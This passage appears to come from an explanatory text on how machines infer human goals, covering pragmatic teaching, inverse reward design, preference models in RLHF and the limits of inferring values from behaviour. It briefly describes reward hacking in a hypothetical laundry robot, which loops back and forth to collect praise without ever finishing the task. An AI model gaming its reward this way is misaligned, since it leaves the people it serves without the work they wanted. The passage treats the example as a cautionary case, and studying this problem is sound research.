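The results look quite different in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022). The paper simulated two robot arms, a teacher and a learner, that arranged three coloured blocks into any of 35 configurations. Many demonstrations were ambiguous. For example, if the red and green blocks are together and the teacher moves the blue one next to them, the teacher's goal could be to bring blue close to red or to bring all three together.

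The pedagogical teacher received extra reward in training whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements. This cut the share of ambiguous demonstrations from 64% to 9% in test situations where confusion was possible. The pragmatic learner received the same kind of extra reward for its own movements. The table shows how often the learner correctly inferred the teacher's goal.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
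|---|---|---|
| Naive teacher, literal learner | 30.9% | 75.3% |
| Naive teacher, pragmatic learner | 61.3% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 69.2% | 84.7% |

With few demonstrations, the pragmatic learner did twice as well as the literal one even when the teacher was naive, a result that Milli and Dragan's ranking rules out.

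This is because "pragmatic" means something else here. This learner has no model of the teacher and doesn't assume that anyone is trying to inform it, so it can't misjudge whether it is being taught. It infers which goal would have led it to move as the demonstrator did, and the extra reward trains it to move differently for different goals. The literal learner was also still learning how to do the task, so it was far from the best response that the theorem requires.

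The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right, so the learner could discard bad interpretations, whereas Milli and Dragan's robot had only the demonstration. The teacher-learner experiment is good evidence that clear demonstrations and practice at telling goals apart help artificial learners, especially when demonstrations are scarce, but it isn't evidence that a robot should assume people are teaching it.

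### Working out whether someone is teaching

A robot need not commit to either assumption. In the grass example, an observer who assigns probability q to the walker being a teacher will assign probability 2/(3 − q) to "forbidden" after seeing her take the pavement.

| Belief that she is teaching | Probability of "forbidden" after pavement | Average score with a teacher | Average score with a literal walker |
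|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | −0.20 | −0.48 |
| 50% | 80% | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| 90% | 95% | −0.02 | −0.79 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | minus infinity |

An observer that starts with a 50% belief that the walker is teaching gets nearly half of the possible benefit if she is, and loses very little if she is walking literally. Almost all the danger comes from being certain that she is teaching.

The observer can also learn whether a walker is a teacher or a literal walker. If half of all lawns are open to walkers, a teacher will cross about half of them and a literal walker about a quarter. Someone who crosses five lawns out of ten is about four times as likely to be a teacher as a literal walker, and someone who crosses two is about six times as likely to be a literal walker as a teacher. But this works only if the observer is right about how many lawns are open. If every lawn were open, a literal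 walker would also cross about half of them.

*Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) developed this approach for robots. In its example, a driverless car is following a human driver who slows down. She might be teaching the car to slow down too, or signalling that it should pass. The robot starts with a probability for every combination of what the person wants to convey and how she conveys it, and updates these probabilities together by Bayes' rule.

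In one simulation, a person points to a short screw and the robot must then sort the rest into short and long. Some people point to the longest screw that still counts as short, which is the most helpful choice, and others point to a short screw at random.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the robot learns. There are ten screws, from 1 to 10 cm long, and the longest one that counts as short is equally likely to be any of them. The person points to the 4 cm screw. If she chose it carefully, the limit for a short screw is 4 cm. If she chose at random from the short screws, the probability that the limit is 4 cm is only 23%. A robot that considers both kinds of person equally likely puts that probability at 60%.

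If she points to the 4 cm screw again, the robot becomes 84% sure that she is choosing carefully and 89% sure that the limit is 4 cm. If she points to the 2 cm screw instead, she must be choosing at random, and the robot's probability for a 4 cm limit falls to 33%.

Across 100,000 simulated users, Losey and O'Malley's robot made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one strategy for everyone. It also did better over time than a robot that allowed for both strategies but never updated their probabilities. In one test, 90% of users chose carefully, but the robot started with an estimate of 50%. It still eventually performed about as well as a robot that was given each user's strategy.

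A larger test used grids on which simulated users leaned towards or away from nearby rewards to varying degrees. The robot that inferred each user's leaning lost significantly less reward than two robots that each assumed a fixed, extreme leaning, one in each direction. However, the users' leanings were spread evenly between those extremes, so a robot that assumed no leaning, as the ordinary Boltzmann model does, would have been a stronger baseline.

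The method seems sensible, but these users were all simulated, and nearly all followed one of the strategies the robot was considering. Milli and Dragan's negative result came from real people, whose teaching differed from both models in unknown ways. Inferring which of two strategies someone is using won't help much if they are using a third. Losey and O'Malley also tested users who added random noise to their demonstrations, and the robot still performed well, but noise is probably easier to handle than an unfamiliar way of teaching.

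Ho and colleagues gave people's demonstrations from the tile task to an observer that was unsure whether it was being taught. The observer put a significantly higher probability on teaching when the person had been showing, but the difference was only about 0.09, so a single demonstration seems to be a weak clue.

### Language models and an unreliable speaker

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models released in 2025 would adapt to the person instructing them. The models built structures from coloured blocks for two speakers, who sometimes left out a colour or a number. For example, after asking for a stack of three green blocks, a speaker might ask for another stack without giving its colour. The natural inference is that it should also be green.

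This inference was always right with the first speaker, Pia. With the second, Lisa, it was right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions, although anything she did specify was reliable. After each structure, the models learned what the speaker had wanted.

On a scale from 1 to 4, all three models rated their confidence lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. The difference was 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Their confidence in complete instructions didn't depend on the speaker, so they seemed to doubt only the inference, not everything Lisa said.

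In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question lost 5. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of guessing right is below 75%. A model that had worked out how the two speakers differ would ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and never ask Pia.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
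|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly everything, so it lost almost 60 points on unnecessary questions to Pia, who was reliable. GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest change in confidence but never asked Lisa anything. Guessing the usual meaning of her 12 incomplete instructions loses 40 points on average, while asking about all of them earns 60.

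People who did a similar task asked questions on 37.1% of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5% with the pragmatic one, even though nobody answered. These figures overstate how readily people ask, because they cover only the 40 people, half of the sample, who asked at least one question. The difference between the speakers is still far larger than Gemini's.

When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, all three described Pia as easier to follow. They also reported that Lisa left out information more often, but both speakers left out the same amount. The models detected a problem with Lisa's instructions but attributed it to the missing words rather than to how they filled them in.

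## Instructions, corrections and ratings as communicative acts

When Lisa left a colour out of her instructions, the language models had to decide how much to infer from the omission. Every signal people give a machine raises the same question. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside may only want to move the arm, or may be telling the robot to keep away from that spot in future.

### Signals as choices

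*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers a common way to interpret such signals. The robot needs to know which options the person was choosing from, and what robot behaviour each option stands for (the paper calls this the grounding). It then assumes that the person chose well, apart from Boltzmann noise:

P(signal | R) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour the signal stands for)

When someone compares two video clips of a robot, the options are the two clips, and each clip shows the behaviour being judged. Other signals, such as pushing the robot or pressing a button, are harder to interpret because the person isn't given a list of options and the push or button press has no reward of its own.

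Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full mug across a desk, over a laptop, and a woman pushes the arm 20 cm to the side. Her options were all the pushes she could have given, including none. Each push stands for a whole path, the original bent smoothly to pass through the point where she moved the arm. To keep the example small, suppose she could push the arm only by 0, 10 or 20 cm.

| Push | Worth if she cares about the laptop | Worth if she doesn't |
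|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0 |
| 10 cm | −2 | −0.5 |
| 20 cm | −1 | −1 |

At β = 1, the probability that she gives the 20 cm push is 67% if she cares about the laptop and 19% if she doesn't. A robot that started at even odds should now be 78% sure that she cares, and should plan its next trip differently. It would learn nothing from the push if it merely let her move its arm.

This calculation assumes that she chose the push for its effect on this one movement. If she shoves the arm 40 cm to make a point, the robot may conclude that she wants mugs kept nearly half a metre from laptops.

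The same method applies when a person switches a robot off. A robot mower is about to cross a flower bed, and its owner can switch it off or do nothing. The method treats switching it off as choosing for the mower to stay where it is, and doing nothing as choosing for it to carry on. Suppose stopping is worth 0 to her, and carrying on is worth −2 if she minds about the flowers and 2 if she doesn't. She then switches it off 88% of the time if she minds and 12% if she doesn't, so switching it off is evidence that she minds, with a likelihood ratio of about 7 to 1.

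By the same reasoning, every time she lets the mower cross the bed, the odds shift 7 to 1 the other way. That is fair if she is watching. If she is at work, she can't press the button, so her failure to press it is not evidence. If the mower didn't account for her absence, its odds after three crossings would be about 400 to 1 in favour of "she doesn't mind". *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* acknowledges that when the robot has to guess the options, it may guess wrong and infer the wrong reward.

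A person's choice of which kind of signal to give, which the paper calls a meta-choice, can also be informative. If the mower had only an off button, its owner would be equally likely to press it whether she objected to the route or wanted no mowing at all. Suppose she could also nudge the mower round the flowers, which would be worth 2 to her if she objected only to the route and −2 if she wanted no mowing. Switching it off would then be evidence for "no mowing" by nearly 7 to 1.

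### A written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argue in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a machine should treat the reward function its designer writes as evidence about what she intended. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function with lawns and dirt paths in mind, but the robot then comes across lava, which she had not considered.

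They assume that a designer is likelier to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she would really like in the environments she is thinking of:

P(written R | true R) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the written R produces in training)

Suppose her function deducts 1 point for every step and doesn't mention lava. The robot can take a four-step shortcut with two steps on lava, or an eight-step route around it. If the robot takes the function literally, it loses 4 points on the shortcut and 8 on the longer route, so it crosses the lava.

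A robot using inverse reward design asks what else she could have meant. Suppose it considers three possible values for a step on lava.

| True value of a step on lava | Shortcut | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −21 | −44 | −8 |
| −1 | −4 | −8 |
| 19 | 36 | −8 |

The engineer's test environment had no lava, so her function would have produced the same behaviour there in all three cases. It is therefore no evidence about lava. It is good evidence about grass, because a wrong penalty for grass would have shown up in her tests.

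A robot that knows this will cross the lava anyway if it maximises its expected reward, because the average value of the shortcut is still −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot plan for the worst case instead, so it takes the long way round. They note that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and expect that asking the designer will be important.

In the tile experiments, a pragmatic observer could learn from the colours a teacher avoided because the teacher had all three colours in mind. The engineer never thought about lava, so the robot should infer nothing from her leaving it out. If she had tested the robot near lava and still deducted only 1 point, the robot would have good reason to take the deduction literally. The method therefore depends on the robot knowing which situations the engineer considered.

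The exact calculation is usually too hard, so one approximation reduces the problem to ordinary IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in the test environment under the written function, then infers a reward function as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

On simulated maps, robots using inverse reward design avoided lava better than a robot that took the designer's reward function literally, even with no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings. The task was much harder for every robot when the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted terrain into grass, dirt and target, because this program could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test human designers. Their model covers only random errors, but human designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

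### Praise and punishment

A standard reinforcement learning program that receives praise as its reward will try to collect as much praise as possible. Suppose a robot has to carry laundry four steps to a bedroom. Its owner gives it 1 point for every step towards the bedroom and takes away half a point for every step back. The robot earns 4 points if it goes straight there and 9 if it first steps forwards and backwards ten times. It can earn still more by continuing to step back and forth without ever reaching the bedroom.

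The owner's feedback was clear about where to go. She could have prevented the loop by taking away a full point for each step back, but she would have had to think of her feedback as a reward to be maximised. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, note that people do not typically give this kind of reinforcement. They cite a 2019 paper by Ho and colleagues that reached the conclusion in its title, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

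According to studies cited in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does relative to their expectations. The paper therefore interprets praise as a choice of what the robot did over what the person expected, and punishment as the opposite choice.

Suppose a robot folds a shirt, and the fold is worth 5 to its owner. If she expects a fold worth 3, she praises the robot 88% of the time at β = 1. A month later, she expects a fold worth 7 and praises the same fold only 12% of the time. A robot that treats praise as reward will conclude that its folding has become worse. A robot that accounts for her expectations can avoid this mistake, but it has to find out what she expected, which she may never have shown.

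### When people instruct and when they describe

People can also say what they want, either with an instruction, such as "pick that mushroom", or with a description, such as "blue mushrooms are bad". Sumers and colleagues argue that the better choice depends on how long the listener will have to manage alone.

In their task, a guide advises a tourist picking mushrooms. A green mushroom is worth 2 points, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1 point and stripes subtract 1. Each patch has three of the nine possible kinds, and the tourist picks one. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones.

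Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a plain red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). A literal tourist who is told to pick a particular mushroom does so if it is there and otherwise picks at random. If given a description instead, the tourist looks for a feature described as good or avoids one described as bad. The table shows the average points for three possible messages.

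| Message | First patch | Each later patch | Total over 2 patches | Total over 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 3.38 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 3.83 |

The instruction is best if the tourist will visit only this patch. With four patches, the best of these messages is about green mushrooms, although the guide can't see any.

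A pragmatic listener can use this pattern in reverse. If the guide gives an instruction, she is probably thinking about the present patch, and the listener should be careful about generalising from it. If she gives a description, she probably expects it to be useful later. The listener jointly infers her reward function and how far ahead she is thinking, much as Losey and O'Malley's robot jointly inferred what a person wanted to convey and how they taught.

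Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists visiting one, two or four patches by choosing from 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. All but three participants used both kinds of message. Participants favoured instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips.

The researchers then gave the 2,772 messages to several simulated listeners and calculated how many points each would average on future patches. The best possible score was 1.75. A literal listener scored 0.79, and two that assumed a fixed number of patches scored 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that knew the real number scored 0.93, and one that inferred it scored 0.94. The listener that inferred the number did slightly better because the guides did not follow the theory perfectly, and it could allow for guides who planned less far ahead than the trip required.

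Here, even the listeners with a fixed assumption did better than the literal one, but that result depends on the speaker. In simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a listener who assumed the speaker was thinking further ahead did worse than a literal one when the speaker was thinking only about the present patch. Milli and Dragan found the same danger in mistaking a doer for a teacher.

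Participants also cared about the truth more than the model predicted. A guide who wants only to increase the tourist's score might say that spots are worth 2, because exaggerating makes the tourist more likely to pick a spotted mushroom. Participants regularly said that spots are worth 1, which was true but less effective. A listener who knew this could draw stronger conclusions from what they said.

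### Combining words with actions

Many instructions make sense only alongside what the speaker is doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that interprets a person's words and actions together. In one puzzle, a player who wants one of four gems asks for a red key when the board has three.

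CLIPS assumes that she has a plan for both players, carries out her own part, and mentions some of the assistant's part. For each gem, it works out what such a plan would be and calculates

P(gem) × P(her actions | plan) × P(her words | plan)

A language model estimates the last factor, which is the probability that someone with that plan would use those words. Suppose the gems start out equally likely. Her steps fit the yellow and blue gems four times as well as the others, and her words fit the yellow and green gems four times as well as the rest. Either clue alone gives the yellow gem a probability of 40%, but together they raise it to 64%.

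CLIPS infers what the person it is helping wants only from what she says and does, not from the assistant's own behaviour. If the assistant had been standing still and assumed that this was part of her plan, it would infer that she wants a gem she can reach without help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 of these puzzles and 25 simulated household tasks. They also asked 100 people to judge 15 puzzles each. The literal assistant in the table looks for the easiest way to do what the player asked, without considering her goal.

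| Who interprets the request | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Same, household tasks | Share of the right help chosen, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 63% | 97% |
| People | 67% | – | 85% |
| CLIPS with words only | 55% | 37% | 83% |
| CLIPS with actions only | 31% | 25% | 40% |
| Literal assistant | – | – | 54% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | – | 26% |

CLIPS could also infer details the speaker left out. When the player asked for one red key but needed two, it fetched both. When someone put three plates on a table and asked for the forks and knives, CLIPS had to infer that she wanted three of each.

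The comparison with GPT-4V is out of date, since that model is from 2023. The comparison with the single-clue versions is more useful because it shows how much CLIPS gained from combining words and actions. However, the researchers wrote the requests themselves, and the simulated person in the tests planned for both players, as CLIPS assumed. CLIPS also has to evaluate every possible goal in turn, which would be impossible in most real homes, and it can't ask a question when it is unsure.

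### What a comparison expresses

Developers who train language models often ask people which of two outputs they prefer. To learn a reward function from the answers, they have to assume what a preference means, usually that the person adds up the rewards in each option and tends to prefer the larger sum, as in the Boltzmann formula.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They use the same formula but replace each sum with minus the clip's regret, or the reward lost by not choosing perfectly. When actions have predictable results, this is

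regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

V is the total reward someone could still collect from that point by choosing perfectly.

Their example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car is already close to the wall and gets away with a scrape. With some invented numbers:

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
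|---|---|---|
| Value of the starting position | 0 | −5 |
| Sum of rewards in the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the final position | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Under the summed-reward model with β = 1, a person would prefer the first clip 99.3% of the time, because nothing bad has happened in it yet. Under the regret model, they would almost certainly prefer the second. Most people would surely choose the second clip, so a robot that assumed summed reward might wrongly infer that they like scraping walls.

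The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket to a clip of someone sensibly not buying a ticket, while the regret model predicts the opposite.

Knox and colleagues taught 50 people how a delivery van earned and lost money, then collected 1,812 of their preferences between clips of the van. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model, with a log loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, while guessing would score 0.69. These scores mean that the typical probability given to a person's actual choice was about 57%, 54% and 50% respectively, so neither model predicted individual choices very well. The regret model's advantage was clearer when the researchers used the preferences to train a van. It produced near-optimal driving more often with small amounts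 of data, although both models did well with enough data.

For chatbots, the difference has mattered less so far. People usually compare single replies, so there is no sequence of decisions to add up. Knox and colleagues also later found that the main training method can follow from either model. The difference should matter more when people compare long conversations or an AI agent's work over many steps, where a lucky result can hide bad decisions.

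### Changing the raters to fit the model

If people don't state their preferences the way a training method assumes, developers can change the method or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

In the first experiment, showing people the summed rewards beside each clip raised the share of their preferences that matched the summed-reward model from 48.6% to 75.3%. Showing them the regret raised the share that matched the regret model from 55.9% to 75.8%. This shows that people are easy to influence, but developers couldn't display these numbers in practice because they would already need to know the reward function.

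The researchers then taught one group of ten people to calculate summed reward and another group of ten to calculate regret. Each group followed the model it had been taught significantly more closely than an untrained group did (p = 0.0012 for summed reward and 0.0025 for regret). Training in regret also led to better learned reward functions, but training in summed reward led to worse ones, even though the paper's conclusion reports an improvement from all the training.

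When people learned a model in the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game, only the summed-reward training had a significant effect on their preferences. People trained on the regret model found it harder to focus, and untrained people's preferences were already fairly close to that model, so training had less room to improve the match.

Changing the question was easier but had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift in people's choices towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how closely choices followed the regret model. These groups had only nine people each, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

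One objection is that this changes the person to suit the algorithm, when the algorithm should be learning from the person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the person's reward function alone and change only how the person expresses it. Their experiments can't really test this, because the participants judged clips by a reward function the researchers had taught them, not by their own values.

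The participants' ratings give some support to the objection. In the experiment with two games, people trained in regret rated their agreement with the model at 6.6 out of 7, while those trained in summed reward rated theirs at 4.8. The second group was learning to give answers it agreed with less. Making a vague question more precise seems harmless and probably helpful, but training people to answer against their own judgement is harder to defend, especially when the resulting reward function is worse.

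Raters also change their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people adjusted their judgements when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Suppose a woman finds a blunt reply more useful than a polite one but chooses the polite one because she thinks chatbots should be polite. She is trying to teach the chatbot, but a developer who applies either the summed-reward or the regret model will record her choice as her opinion of the two replies.

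## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

The woman who picks the polite reply may simply like politeness, or she may like bluntness and be trying to teach the chatbot manners. Both explanations predict the same choice every time, so a developer can't decide between them by collecting more of her ratings. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that every attempt to infer what people want from what they do has this problem. Their argument has four premises:

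1. What a person does depends on a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into actions, so it includes all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots.
2. An observer sees the actions, but not the reward function or the planner.
3. For every possible reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly those actions.
4. Looking for the simplest combination of planner and reward function does not pick out the true one.

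If these are right, an observer has to assume something about how people plan, and can't get that assumption from watching them.

Suppose a colleague makes tea every morning, although coffee is also available. At least four combinations fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful assistant would bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best drink | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea |
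| Picks the worst drink | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Coffee |
| Makes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Does whatever pays most at that moment | 1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 otherwise | Nothing, since she already has all she wants |

In the second row, a perfect minimiser of −R acts just like a perfect maximiser of R. Changing the signs of both β and Q in the Boltzmann formula likewise leaves every probability the same. Observers can resolve this ambiguity only by assuming that β is positive.

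The first premise is a minimal assumption, because the planner can be any function. If people don't have a single reward function, like the dieter with two systems, the observer has more to infer. The second premise is less secure, since an observer could also ask people questions or study their brains. Their answers are more behaviour, though, and people can be wrong about themselves. The third premise is true by construction, because for any behaviour we can define a planner that always produces it, regardless of the reward function.

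Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem. The usual ambiguity in IRL can be reduced by watching someone who perfectly maximises a reward function R in enough different environments, which can show whether she values one thing or another. But a perfect minimiser of −R would act the same way in all of them. An assistant that knows nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out a very bad outcome. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

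### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often have many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

By this measure, the strange combinations in the table are never much longer than the simplest combination that fits a person's behaviour. Any combination that fits contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into "a planner that always does this" with a reward of zero. This has been proved for programming languages in which such basic operations are short.

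Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true combination is much longer, because it must contain the person's behaviour and specify how far each action departs from what they want. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To represent this as a bias, the program must specify what each person would have paid without the effect. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the order of questions can change even how they judge their own values.

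The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if it is false, the strange combinations are still among the simplest, along with the true one.

A more promising objection is that small differences in length can matter a lot. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But the shorter explanation need not be the true one, and opposite preferences can take about the same length to describe. "Choose the smallest" is about as long as "choose the largest", and changing the signs in a list of someone's likes turns it into a list of dislikes.

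Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a proof that similar results hold if slow programs also count as complex. Requiring only a simple planner or only a simple reward function doesn't help either, because each of the strange combinations has a trivial planner, a trivial reward function, or both.

### Assumptions that could fill the gap

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely or what counts as approximately rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational.

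One simple assumption is that people usually get easy choices right. Suppose a man can keep £1,000 or throw it away, and he keeps it. He can then win another £1,000 by correctly saying whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, and he gets it wrong. An observer who treats easy choices as better evidence will conclude that he likes money and can't calculate the digit. Without this assumption, the observer could equally well conclude that he knows the digit and dislikes winning money.

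Another kind of assumption concerns what happens inside the person's head. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob could beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer who could see her reasoning would know whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

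This requires the observer to know which part of the program stands for "chance of winning", which is hard in unfamiliar software and much harder in a brain. In practice we would watch Alice in other games, such as ones where she already knew Bob's cards. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that we need normative assumptions to interpret those games too. That is true, but the assumption can be quite weak, such as that knowing Bob's cards doesn't reverse what she wants.

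### A complete record of what someone would do

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, makes a related argument that doesn't rely on strange planners. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still unsolved.

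Suppose a complete table of a mayor's behaviour shows that she would approve a ring road if she read the traffic forecast before lunch, and reject it if she read the forecast afterwards. A perfect imitation of the mayor would make both decisions. To do better than she does, an assistant has to know which decision is the mistake, and the table doesn't record that. The assistant needs a model of her mistakes to decide which parts of her behaviour to imitate. Predicting her behaviour more accurately doesn't help, because the table already predicts it perfectly.

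Christiano accepts that simple models of human error work in narrow tasks such as driving. He doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions come from many interacting processes. He also expects that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as describing everything they do. Cognitive science might even show that there is no definite answer to how people fall short.

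One reply, which Mindermann and Armstrong accept, is that people infer each other's goals much better than chance, so usable assumptions must exist. But people are mostly guessing the goals of others who think much as they do, in situations where they would notice a bad guess. Their success is less reassuring in the case of the mayor's road, where people may disagree about what the mistake is.

Deliberation might replace the model of mistakes. The assistant could give the mayor more information and time, see how her decision changes, and try to predict what she would decide with unlimited amounts of both. Christiano prefers this kind of approach to looking for a hidden reward function. One advantage is that the mayor mostly corrects herself. But someone has to choose what information she sees and in what order, and the order can affect people's judgements. So this approach also needs a normative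 assumption about which kinds of reflection improve a decision.

A third reply is that an assistant may not need to know whether people would prefer a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta, as long as it knows enough to avoid disasters and not take power away from people. A fairly short description of human limitations might be enough for that. This seems the most convincing reply, because nearly everyone has strong, similar preferences about disasters. It still assumes that people generally try to avoid what they dislike, but hardly anyone would dispute that.

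### Learning biases from data

If nobody can write down a good model of human mistakes, a machine might be able to learn one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner. Because of the impossibility result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the observer knows the rewards in some of these tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

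Their tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. The 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator were a perfect planner, five planners with systematic biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers scored the inferred rewards by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following them.

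| Method | Share of maximum reward, average over all demonstrators | Correct predictions of the perfect planner's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational choices | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

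Learning the planner improved results by 7 to 22 percentage points over assuming one. The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without the assumption that the demonstrator was competent, the network predicted her moves better than any other method but learned almost nothing about what she wanted.

Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. The researchers describe the benefit of learning biases as small compared with this loss, but their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner beat the learned ones for every demonstrator with a systematic bias and no noise, although it wasn't designed for any of those biases. With a demonstrator who was noisy but had no systematic bias, however,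 it recovered only 9%, compared with 91% for both learned planners. Its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%.

A constant bias is also a strong assumption. Someone may be overconfident about deadlines and timid about money, so an observer who learned a model of how they plan from one would draw the wrong conclusions about the other. No real people took part in these tests.

### How wrong a human model can be

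Since every human model will be wrong to some extent, it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) identify these errors for an observer with unlimited data in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the observer uses the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward function will lead to the right optimal behaviour as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one, however their other choices are distributed. If several actions are equally good, they must be equally likely. This condition is fairly loose, but the woman who usually gives in to doughnuts does not meet it.

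An observer might want to rank every possible policy correctly, not just find the best one. In that case, the only harmless misspecification is a wrong value of β. Under the model of perfect choice, no misspecification is harmless, even if the observer only wants to find the best policy.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can do harm under all of the standard models. Suppose a woman's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. Take any reward function that fits her behaviour, and add 910 points for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty counts for 910 when she enters, so the two additions cancel and the new reward function fits equally well. With her real discount factor, the penalty counts for only 900, so each visit to the kitchen is worth an extra 10 points, or 10,000 if the additions are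 a thousand times larger. A robot that used this reward function with the right discount factor might spend nearly all its effort sending her to the kitchen.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how much wrong assumptions can distort an inferred reward function. Their scale runs from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5, which is already very large. The same is true of errors about how actions change the world.

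Slightly misjudging how a person behaves can be just as bad. At β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 units makes tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference makes it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, which counts as a distance of 1. The wrong drink would hardly matter to either person, but the measure does not account for the size of the preference. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result even when all the candidate reward functions are the same overall size.

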